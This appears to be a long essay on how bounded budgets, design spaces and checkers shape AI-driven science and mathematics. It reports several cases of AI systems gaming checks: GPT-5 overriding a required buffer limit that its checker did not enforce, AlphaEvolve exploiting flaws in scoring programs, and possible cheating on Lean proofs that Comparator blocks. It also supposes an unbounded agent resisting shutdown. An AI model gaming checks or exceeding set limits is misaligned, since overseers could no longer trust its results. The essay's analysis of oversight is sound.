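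Most scientific searches look more like the open maze. Chemists often put the number of possible drug-sized molecules at around 10⁶⁰. A program that generated a billion new ones every second would need more than 10⁴³ years to make them all, and nearly all would be useless. Lehman and Stanley later proposed a version in which a robot must also meet a minimum standard before the program copies it. This standard resembles a satisficer's threshold, and it keeps the search away from empty regions without setting its direction. Someone still has to choose the standard, just as Lehman and Stanley chose to compare robots by where they stopped rather than, for example, by how often they turned left.

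### Free exploration and unlimited optimization

Flexner, Bush and novelty search all give reasons to doubt the value of fixed targets. An AI system could choose its topics freely and still pursue them within limits, so these reasons don't show that it would need an open-ended goal to make surprising discoveries.

A Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) investigator can switch research questions without asking permission. She may want to understand how cells divide, an aim with no upper limit, but she doesn't try to maximize that understanding regardless of the consequences. She teaches, goes home in the evening and sometimes loses interest. She also can't take over the laboratory next door. After five years the institute decides whether to continue her appointment, and her funding ends if it doesn't.

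Exploration and unlimited optimization can occur separately or together. A program told to improve its chess as much as it can might make endless small adjustments and never try anything surprising. An agent told to keep maximizing the novelty of its discoveries forever would explore widely, but it would have the same reasons to gather computers and resist shutdown as the agent told to cure Alzheimer's. Replacing a goal like "cure this disease" with curiosity therefore doesn't make an agent safe. Novelty search was harmless because each run had a limited number of attempts and the robots could only move around a simulated maze.

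A laboratory could offer an AI system much the same terms as HHMI offers its investigators, letting it choose its own question and method within a fixed computing budget, a deadline and a list of permitted experiments. The list would matter more than it does for a compound screen, because there would be no plan to review until the system chose one. The laboratory would also need people to review the work afterward and judge which surprises were valuable. The system might still choose dull questions, since some studies suggest that AI tools narrow the range of topics scientists work on.

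Some good ideas go unfunded because research money is limited. Katalin Karikó spent much of the 1990s failing to win grants for her work on messenger RNA, and the University of Pennsylvania demoted her in 1995. Her research with Drew Weissman later made the main COVID-19 vaccines possible, and they shared a Nobel Prize in 2023. An agent that never gave up would have kept working on messenger RNA, but it would also have kept working on hopeless ideas. Karikó could continue because colleagues who had funding believed in the work when grant reviewers did not. Her case is a good argument for longer grants and for having several funders who disagree with one another.

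## Self-driving laboratories: optimization inside a fixed design space

In a self-driving laboratory, people usually choose the question, software chooses each experiment, and robots carry it out. The software uses the results to choose the next experiment until the planned runs are finished. Unlike a Howard Hughes investigator, who can change her question whenever she likes, the software optimizes only within limits that people have set. These laboratories are therefore a good place to see how much a bounded optimizer can discover.

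### How the software picks an experiment

Suppose a laboratory wants a higher yield from a chemical reaction. Before the first run, people decide which variables the software may change and within what ranges, what it should maximize, and how many runs it gets. The permitted combinations of values make up the design space. Ten ingredients at five possible amounts each give 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly ten million. Running 36,000 tests would cover less than 0.4% of them.

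The software therefore fits a statistical model to the results so far. For each untested combination, the model predicts an average result μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures its uncertainty. A rule then uses both numbers to pick the next run. Statisticians call this Bayesian optimization, and one common rule is to pick the candidate with the highest expected improvement. If the best result so far is f*, then

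EI = (μ − f*)·Φ(z) + σ·φ(z), where z = (μ − f*)/σ.

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The formula gives the average amount by which a candidate would beat the current best, counting any failure to beat it as zero. Here are two candidates when the best result so far is 70.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
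| Predicted average | 72 | 68 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 8 |
| z | 2 | −0.25 |
| Chance of beating 70 | 98% | 40% |
| Average gain if it does | 2.06 | 5.71 |
| Expected improvement | 2.01 | 2.29 |

The software tries B, even though the model's prediction for B is below 70. A would almost certainly bring an improvement, but only a small one. The choice depends on an accurate estimate of uncertainty. If the model gave B a standard deviation of 7 instead of 8, B's expected improvement would drop to 1.91 and the software would try A.

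The rule values each run only by the improvement expected from that run, so it gives no weight to how the data might improve later choices. It does suggest stopping when no candidate's expected improvement is worth the cost of a run, the same condition that defines Weitzman's reservation value. Newer laboratories often choose experiments by other methods, including a language model's judgment, but they divide the work between people and software in much the same way.

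### The A-Lab's disputed materials

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, its builders described giving it 58 target compounds that calculations had predicted would be stable. They also chose the starting powders and counted an attempt as successful if the target made up more than half of the product. Software proposed recipes modelled on published ones, robots mixed and heated the powders, and an X-ray instrument measured the products. If the first recipes failed, another program used the results to choose new ones. For each target, the A-Lab therefore behaved like a satisficer, looking for a recipe that met the standard rather than the best possible recipe.

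After 17 days, the A-Lab's builders reported making 41 of the 58 compounds and described them as new. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded in 2024 that the lab had discovered no new materials. Their main objection was that the calculations assumed each kind of atom sits in its own fixed positions in the crystal, whereas real heated powders are often disordered, with two metals swapping places at random. The ordered and disordered versions of a compound can produce very similar X-ray patterns. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. They also found the automated analysis of the X-ray data unreliable.

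Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that *Nature* later corrected the paper. The critique does not undermine the claim that robots can make powders with little help. But the A-Lab's test of success counted a known disordered compound as a new ordered one, so more runs would only have repeated the mistake.

The A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Sisson. An AI agent interprets results and proposes the next round of experiments, but people still set the direction of research and decide what to test. When a rack jams at night, a graduate student gets an alert and can try to fix the problem remotely.

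### GPT-5 and the price of a protein

Biologists can make proteins without living cells by mixing DNA and other ingredients into an extract of broken-open cells. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. They aimed to minimize the cost per gram of making one fluorescent protein this way.

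The standard procedure used nine microlitres of each 20-microlitre reaction for cell extract, DNA and a basic buffer, and left 11 for GPT-5 to fill from a list of reagents. Each plate held four copies of each of 78 mixtures. A checking program rejected designs that broke its rules about layout, controls and permitted amounts. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the robots.

During the runs people prepared, loaded and unloaded supplies. They also changed the set-up over the six rounds, which took six months.

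| Round | Mixtures tested | What people changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,502 | Adjusted some stock solutions to make the measurements less noisy |
| 1 | 1,656 | Gave GPT-5 the results of round 0 |
| 2 | 3,586 | Began adding reagents that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 3,211 | Improved the DNA and cell extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data tools and a paper describing the best previous mixture |
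| 4 | 4,244 | No major change |
| 5 | 7,809 | Selected designs with a scoring guide written by experts |

These figures add up to about 28,000 mixtures, though the paper also gives totals of 29,527 and 36,000. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory at Stanford held that record, called the new result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

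It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-5, because costs and yields improved sharply in round 3, when people had changed several things at once. The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of reaction divided by the grams of protein it yields. From the paper's figures, a litre of the old mixture cost about $1,676 and a litre of the new one about $1,283. Roughly $330 of the $390 saving came from using less cell extract and DNA, which the standard procedure kept at fixed amounts. GPT-5 still had to find a mixture that made more protein with less of both. Smith and colleagues took the $698 figure from the earlier publication instead of running the two mixtures side by side, and they report no comparison with an ordinary optimizer using the same robots. OpenAI and Ginkgo funded the work and employed everyone who wrote the paper.

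Only two of the 480 plates had serious design flaws. On one, a unit error left the wells with only glucose and ribose. On the other, GPT-5 overrode the required amount of buffer to make room for more reagents, which pushed the reactions above 20 microlitres. The checking program had no rule against this, so the team added one. The breach was harmless, but it resembles the cheating that METR found in coding tasks, because the model broke an intended limit that the program did not enforce.

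### 1,933 hypotheses about yeast

At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, software played a larger part in choosing what to investigate. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, began with a database of about 60,000 facts about baker's yeast, restricted to properties their laboratory could work with. A program searched it for patterns, such as a link between poor resistance to lithium and low levels of the amino acid arginine inside the cell. The program then matched the patterns to amino acid measurements, which produced 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids.

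Agents built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then planned the experiments. For example, robots tested the lithium hypothesis by adding arginine to the yeast to see whether the yeast would cope better with lithium. They grew each set of cells for 20 hours, then measured growth and the chemicals inside the cells. People prepared stock solutions, sometimes moved plates or files between machines, and checked each plan for safety.

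The experiments covered five amino acids. Brunnsåker and colleagues report nine results, including one follow-up and one hypothesis that the system checked against existing data. Nine is less than 0.5% of the number of hypotheses on the original list.

| Effect on the yeast's resistance | Added substance and source of stress |
|---|---|
| As predicted | Arginine and caffeine; glutamate and spermine; aminoadipate and formic acid |
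| Opposite to the prediction | Glutamate and formic acid; glutamine and acetic acid; lysine and a strong sugar solution |
| No clear effect | Arginine and lithium; proline and lactic acid; proline and formic acid |

Where there was a clear effect, the system predicted its direction correctly in three of six cases, no better than chance. Six results are too few to judge its accuracy, and an interaction can be worth knowing about even if the prediction was wrong. Several of the interactions were apparently new to biologists. But the control substances, which the system had picked because the model linked them to no effect, sometimes had strong effects too. In the test of glutamate and formic acid, the control changed growth far more than glutamate did. The experiments therefore don't show that the system finds interactions more often than choosing substances at random would.

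In the follow-up, the software used data from an earlier experiment to rank chemicals that might protect yeast from formic acid, then tested the highest-ranked one the laboratory had in stock, aminoadipate. Each additional millimole per litre of aminoadipate improved growth under stress by about 7% relative to what the two chemicals' separate effects would predict. But both chemicals are very toxic to yeast on their own, so the apparent protection may partly reflect a limit on how much more damage the second one could do.

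### AutoDNA writes its own procedures

AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, automates more of the planning. Its builders published it in *Nature* in November 2026, after an earlier version, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *上海交大构建 AI 原生科学实验室 AutoDNA 装置*, experts configured the instruments, fixed the procedure and set the rules for optimization in most earlier autonomous laboratories. AutoDNA's builders instead gave each instrument a plain-language description of what it can do and a common way for software to control it.

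AI agents search the literature, choose reagents, write a procedure, turn it into code, analyze the results and revise the plan. In one demonstration, the system converted digital data into a DNA sequence, made and stored the DNA, then read the sequence and reconstructed the data. The Japanese article *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026) reports that this took 11,382 instrument operations and that the recovered data contained no errors. People still refilled supplies and maintained the machines.

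AutoDNA chose many of the methods, but people set the goal and supplied the equipment. Success at data storage is unusually easy to judge, because the recovered file either matches the original or doesn't. As 中村 points out, the demonstration covered particular experiments on prepared equipment, which is much narrower than research in general.

### When the answer is outside the design space

An optimizer can't find options that people left out of its design space. If the best temperature for a reaction is 80 °C but the software can search only between 20 and 60 °C, it will probably settle on 60 °C. People can notice that the best result is at the edge of the range and extend the range. A missing ingredient is harder to notice because the results may look fine without it.

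GPT-5 helped with this problem. In its notes on the experiments, it repeatedly recommended reagents that were not on its list. The researchers asked it to rank them, bought the ones they could and added these in later rounds. Several ended up in the best mixtures. Most of the enzymes GPT-5 suggested were not for sale, so nobody knows whether they would have worked better. A bounded system can evidently suggest additions to its design space without having the power to make them, but this only works if people read the suggestions and are willing to pay for some of them.

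But those suggestions were ways of reaching the same target, and judging the target itself required a separate test. Smith and colleagues tried one of the top mixtures on twelve other proteins. It made detectable amounts of nine, but only six reached levels visible in a standard gel test. Someone who wanted cheap proteins in general would have to change the objective or repeat the search for other proteins.

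### When a good measurement is misleading

Optimizing for the right objective can still go wrong if the instrument measures something slightly different. The mixture that was cheapest in small tubes yielded 3.04 grams of protein per litre there, but only 0.29 in the plates used for screening. Another yielded 2.77 in tubes and 0.78 in plates. Yields were probably higher in tubes because the reactions got more oxygen there. If GPT-5's designers had relied only on average plate yields, the second mixture would have looked much better. People tested promising mixtures by hand in tubes, which gave them a way to catch such reversals.

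Searching many candidates also favours lucky measurements. If 1,000 mixtures are equally good and each measurement has a random error of 10%, the top-scoring mixture will typically appear about 32% better than average. Averaging results from four independent copies of each mixture would halve the error and reduce the false advantage to about 16%. Testing more mixtures makes the problem slightly worse, so a fast laboratory has to reserve some capacity to repeat its best results.

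A further difficulty is that a correct measurement may be evidence about a different hypothesis from the one being tested. In their yeast experiments, Brunnsåker and colleagues wanted to know what happens when glutamate inside a cell rises. The robots added glutamate to the surrounding liquid, but the amount inside did not clearly increase. Any change in growth must then have had another cause, perhaps a chemical that the cell made from glutamate. This was detectable only because the experiment also measured the cells' contents. Similarly, an X-ray pattern can't show whether a powder is a new material unless somebody carefully compares it with materials chemists have already made.

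Mistakes of this kind are expensive to correct in a laboratory. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts biology with mathematics, where software can often check a candidate answer at almost no cost. A biological test is slow and costly, and usually gives only part of the answer. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that the pace of repeated experiments is the bottleneck in much of life science. Faster robots would help with that bottleneck, but they would not have resolved the dispute over the A-Lab's materials.

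### Who chooses the question

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) traces today's systems to two robots developed by Ross King and his colleagues. Adam, first described in 2004, studied yeast genes by choosing experiments to distinguish between competing hypotheses. Eve applied a similar approach to screening possible drugs and led to the modern self-driving laboratory. The Chalmers group used an updated Eve for its yeast experiments, so the system that generated 1,933 hypotheses draws on both robots.

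Of the four newer systems, the Chalmers one comes closest to choosing its own questions. Brunnsåker and colleagues say it needs no intellectual input from people beyond defining its scope and limits. But that scope determined much of what it could investigate, since people chose yeast, the database and the form of the hypotheses. The software ranked the candidates by how strongly the data linked them to an amino acid, not by their importance to biology or medicine. In *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), King says human scientists remain essential for setting priorities and interpreting the wider significance of results.

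Other recent work mostly automates the steps after a research question has been chosen. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) describes how hard it is to turn an intended experiment into samples, reagents, machine actions and quality checks that work on real instruments. A system that does this well could save researchers a lot of time without choosing the question itself.

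Smith and colleagues did not let GPT-5 write the robots' instructions, because they wanted it to explore biology rather than debug laboratory software. They hope to widen the range of "normal science", the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for solving problems within an accepted framework, that self-driving laboratories can do. A system meant to replace such a framework would need a different kind of design space, and nobody knows how to list its variables in advance.

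## Mathematics: answers that can be checked and questions that cannot

A reader can check a mathematical proof just by following every step, without robots or instruments. If the author writes the steps in enough detail, a computer can check them.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. Here is a complete example:

```
theorem add_nothing (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := by
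  rfl
```

The top line names the theorem and states that n + 0 = n for every natural number n (0, 1, 2 and so on). The bottom line is the proof. It uses `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which proves an equation whose two sides are equal by definition. Lean defines addition by two rules, n + 0 = n and n + (k + 1) = (n + k) + 1. The first rule turns n + 0 into n, so Lean accepts the proof.

Lean rejects the same proof for 0 + n = n, even though that claim is also true. Neither rule applies directly when the number on the right is an unspecified n, so the author has to write a longer proof.

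A small part of Lean called the kernel does the final check, testing a detailed version of the proof against fixed logical rules. The check is the same whether a professor, a student or an AI system wrote the proof, so someone who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust the author.

This makes "prove this statement" perhaps the clearest example of a bounded research task. The deliverable is a file the kernel accepts, and a second proof earns nothing extra. An agent with an accepted proof also has almost nothing left to check, unlike the enchanted broomstick, which kept adding water because it could never be sure the cauldron was full.

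Being able to check a proof easily does not limit the search for one, however. If a proof takes 20 steps and each step offers 50 options, there are about 10³⁴ sequences to consider. A program that tries every possible proof in order of length will eventually find one if it exists. If none exists, the program will run forever, and no general method can tell in advance which will happen. Minsky's imaginary agent, which turned the planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, had a checkable task, but only a budget could have limited the resources it used.

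### AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, treats proving a theorem in Lean as a game for one player.

1. To create practice material, a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements.
2. At each point in the game, the position is the list of things still to prove, and a move is a line of Lean code.
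3. A neural network suggests moves and estimates how far each position is from a finished proof. A search program explores the most promising ones.
4. Lean checks every move. When nothing remains to prove, the system has a proof, and it trains the network on its successes.
5. For a very hard problem, the system generates many variations, such as special cases, and practises on those as well.

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

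Some problems require an object instead of a proof, such as a faster method of calculation or a tighter packing of circles (one of EurekAgent's tasks). DeepMind built AlphaEvolve, released in 2025, for such problems.

1. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores its results.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier programs from its collection, favouring those with high scores.
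3. Language models read them and propose changes to the code.
4. The scoring program tests each new version.
5. AlphaEvolve adds promising versions to the collection and starts another round.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The method taught in school takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications, and applying it recursively to 4 × 4 matrices takes 7², or 49. Anyone can confirm AlphaEvolve's method by working through the algebra.

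AlphaEvolve often cannot detect that it has reached the best possible score, so a person has to decide how many rounds to pay for. The scoring program can also have flaws. Terence Tao and several colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found it very good at exploiting such flaws, for example when the code accepted answers that were too imprecise.

Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress, has a set of open problems in which a program checks whether a proposed mathematical object solves the problem. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), a solution enters the headline results only after a mathematician confirms it. The program can't show that no such object exists. Epoch estimates that 10–40% of these problems have no solution of the required kind, and a search on one of those could use up any budget.

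### What a larger budget buys

Epoch AI's newer test, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), avoids that difficulty by accepting either a proof or a disproof. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the many hundreds of problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős, selected 68 that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered both important and difficult. An AI agent gets one attempt at each problem, which ends when the agent produces a valid Lean proof, spends $300 or has worked for 72 hours.

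The test also limits the agent's ability to cheat. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a checker called Comparator, which runs where the agent can't reach it. An agent might try to redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or add the conjecture as an assumption. Comparator blocks both tricks by requiring a proof of the exact original statement from Lean's standard axioms. The agent can tamper with its own copy of Lean, but that doesn't affect the check, because only the proof leaves its workspace.

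Epoch tested five AI models, and only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved any of the 68 problems. It solved two, for $218 and $247. Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, and across all of them Astra solved five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
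| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, about eleven times the roughly $20,000 spent on the official run, and produced two and a half times as many solutions. This comparison overstates what the extra attempts added, because Astra had already disproved problem 1 during the official run. Epoch did not count that result because it had metered Astra at a cheaper model's prices, which gave Astra almost double the intended budget. The further attempts added only the solutions to problems 548 and 571.

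Most of the money went to failed attempts. Astra made 172 complete attempts at 56 of the other problems and solved none. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, that many failures would suggest a success rate below about 2%.

An agent that solves a problem one time in three has about a 70% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts, so retrying makes sense. Retrying is a waste if the agent can't solve the problem at all, but a failed attempt doesn't show which is the case.

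A better model may have helped more than a bigger budget. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. A newer OpenAI model produced many of the solutions, and its average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI has not published how much computing the model used on each problem, and the model did not have to finish a Lean proof within Epoch's limits.

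Those limits matter because writing a proof in Lean can be much harder than finding it. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, its written proof took 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep theorem that the written proof could cite. An agent in Epoch's test could therefore have the right idea but run out of money before finishing the Lean proof.

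Large budgets may matter more for the hardest problems. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a moving fluid can break down after a smooth start. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the work took about 88 hours, plus 17 to translate the proof into Lean and check it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* describes a large swarm of agents and a reported cost of millions of dollars. Nobody outside the company knows whether spending a tenth as much would have been enough. Even with this budget, the agents worked on a single stated problem, and the search ended.

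### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts containing 372 groups of related results. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI says nearly every one came from a single agent answering a single prompt.

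If the claim about single agents is true, bounded jobs can produce large amounts of original mathematics. But in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating it as unverified until other people can use the model. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Human readers have to check the others. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript. The company also revised 14 more. Those 17 are about 2% of the manuscripts,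 but their problems were found almost immediately, so the final share could be much higher. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some of the unformalized proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Careful human review will take a long time. A project called First Proof recently had thirty experts grade 39 AI-written solutions to ten problems, with two or three referees for each solution. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, an OpenAI representative said that about half of the October results were released without full verification. Reviewing half of the 722 manuscripts with two or three referees each would take roughly 700 to 1,100 reports. Reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American.

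The most famous claims therefore remain uncertain. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, described it as "apparently" solved and said experts still had to verify the proof, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

In late October, OpenAI also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how fast computers can solve certain logic puzzles. OpenAI has released a Lean proof of this result. Two of the computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis are examining the work. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that their group has stressed that taking part does not certify the result.

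OpenAI has not released the 1,147-page proof behind a third claim, about the mathematical foundations of particle physics, so outsiders cannot yet confirm or reject it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before making it public.

### What the kernel has actually checked

A Lean proof establishes the statement written in Lean, which may differ from the one its author had in mind. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. The claim that n − 1 is less than n for every natural number therefore fails at n = 0, where it becomes "0 is less than 0". A mathematician who overlooked this could have a valid Lean proof that the claim is false and wrongly conclude that it is also false in ordinary arithmetic.

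Real research problems can be ambiguous in subtler ways. Adamczewski and Bloom discuss an earlier AI system that worked through Lean versions of 353 statements drawn from Erdős's problems. It settled nine statements, but these came from only seven problems, of which only four were clearly resolved. One of the doubtful cases used the word "density", the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. That share may never settle on one value as more numbers are counted, so mathematicians also use an upper and a lower version. The system disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, but the claim for lower density remains open, and a person has to decide which version Erdős meant.

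The written proof is another possible weak point. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

The proof incorrectly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked Astra to put this argument into Lean, Astra used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true, but a reader who saw that the proof had "passed Lean" might have concluded that the written argument was sound.

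OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper also differs from its Lean code in places. For one quantity, the paper's bound uses four extra derivatives, while the Lean code's bound uses five and is therefore weaker. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's, and OpenAI has said its models may have found two distinct proofs. Bastounis and colleagues argue that mathematicians still have to review the written proof like any other paper, though they don't claim it is wrong. The need for review is a loss, because the paper is the version people were supposed to learn from.

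### Which questions are worth asking

The proof checker Lean can verify that 1 + 1 = 2, that 1 + 2 = 3, and so on. An agent rewarded for each new verified theorem could produce these forever. They would all be correct, but nobody would want them. The task "prove this statement" works because somebody has already picked a statement worth proving.

Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems but not to find them. Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems. Adamczewski and Bloom also cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who writes that in his own research, finding the right intermediate results to aim for is often much harder than proving them. A good definition can matter even more, since it determines which questions people can ask, and Lean does not check whether a definition is useful.

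AI systems may already be doing some of this work. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions in the October release, because the questions were so specialized or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had proposed these questions, and OpenAI did not answer when the magazine asked about it. Even if the mathematicians are right, people still decided which results to publish.

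A checker can't show whether a result is new, either. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but Bloom, whose website listed them as open, pointed out that it had found existing solutions in the literature. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that "open" on the website meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution.

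Later results are harder to dismiss, but their originality is still a matter of opinion. Scientific American traces the key step in one of Astra's 2026 results to ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the result creative. Human mathematicians combine old ideas all the time, so using earlier ideas is by itself a weak objection to the result's originality.

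### Thurston on what proofs are for

In his 1994 essay "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics", William Thurston argued that mathematicians should measure their progress by how much they help people understand mathematics, and not only by the theorems they prove. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by using a computer to check far more cases than a person could. Thurston thought the controversy that followed arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was.

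He also described a mistake of his own. Early in his career he proved a rapid series of theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject. They expected him to finish it soon, and his papers were hard for outsiders to learn from. When he moved to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his way of thinking, and that field grew.

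Hundreds of manuscripts arriving at once could drive people away in the same way, especially if they are hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

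Problem 1 in Epoch's set illustrates the work that remains after a correct proof. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set of n numbers could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best known examples had reached about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the largest member can fall below any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ if the set is large enough.

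The proof does not indicate how large the sets must be. While trying to understand it, Bloom rewrote it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found this more natural. He and Adamczewski describe his explanations of Astra's proofs as placeholders until experts write proper papers. No program can check whether such a paper succeeds, because that depends on whether other mathematicians understand the idea and can use it elsewhere.

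Some uses of mathematics don't require understanding why a result is true. A programmer can use AlphaEvolve's 48-step method to multiply grids of numbers without knowing why 48 steps are enough. Thurston's argument matters most when a proof is meant to help people think of the next question.

Google's AI co-mathematician, introduced in May 2026, leaves more of these judgments to people than a system that takes one prompt and returns a proof. Agents search the literature, run calculations and attempt proofs, while a mathematician directs them and can change the question as the work goes on. This is closer to how mathematicians usually work, but the task is harder to bound because the statement to be proved is no longer fixed.

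## AI research run under budgets, stages and human priorities

An agent doing research on software, or on AI itself, can often run an experiment in minutes without a lab robot or a human reviewer. Developers can therefore let it try hundreds of ideas, and they have had to decide when it should stop. Most of their methods resemble those of an ARPA-E director: a written task, a budget, stages and a person who can step in.

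### How EurekAgent divides a problem

EurekAgent, which a team at two Chinese universities released in June 2026, works on problems whose solutions can be scored numerically. It runs ordinary coding agents within set limits and is not itself a new AI model. In its makers' tests, the agents were Claude Code running on GLM-5.1, an open Chinese model. The user supplies a description of the problem, a scoring program, and limits on time and money. *EurekAgent* describes three stages.

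1. **Prepare.** One agent session installs the software and checks that it can submit answers for scoring. If the problem is unclear, it can pause and ask a person.
2. **Propose.** A new session reads the best results so far, searches the web and writes several different ideas, each detailed enough for another session to carry out.
3. **Implement.** A separate session takes each idea, then writes, tests and improves a solution.

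The last two stages repeat for a set number of rounds. In the circle-packing problem, the agents tried to place 26 circles in a unit square to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. They had five rounds of up to three ideas, with 20 minutes for each proposal session and two hours for each implementation session. The implementation sessions ran in parallel, so the rounds could take at most 5 × (20 + 120) = 700 minutes, or just under twelve hours.

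Agents can check the clock, and they get a warning if a deadline is close and they haven't produced the required files. They can't see how much money they have spent. When the money runs out, the system stops the run and saves the files. Agents can't change the time limits, but a user can grant extra time to a stage that ran out before finishing.

EurekAgent also restricts what its agents can do. The scoring program sits outside their workspace, so an agent can submit an answer and receive a score but can't read or change the program. Agents in separate sessions can't see each other's work until the next round, which makes it less likely that they all copy the first decent idea. People can watch every session and type instructions to the agents, though neither is required.

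Within those limits the agents are maximizers, because no score counts as good enough. EurekAgent keeps optimizing until its time runs out, but only inside a confined environment.

### A record by thirteen millionths

| Task | Best earlier result | EurekAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of 26 radii (higher is better) | 2.635986 | 2.635999 |
| Bound for Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380876 | 0.380870 |
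| Bound for an autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.502863 | 1.502861 |
| Running time of a graphics-processor routine, in microseconds | 2,096 | 2,005 |
| Medals in seven machine-learning contests | 5 | 6 |

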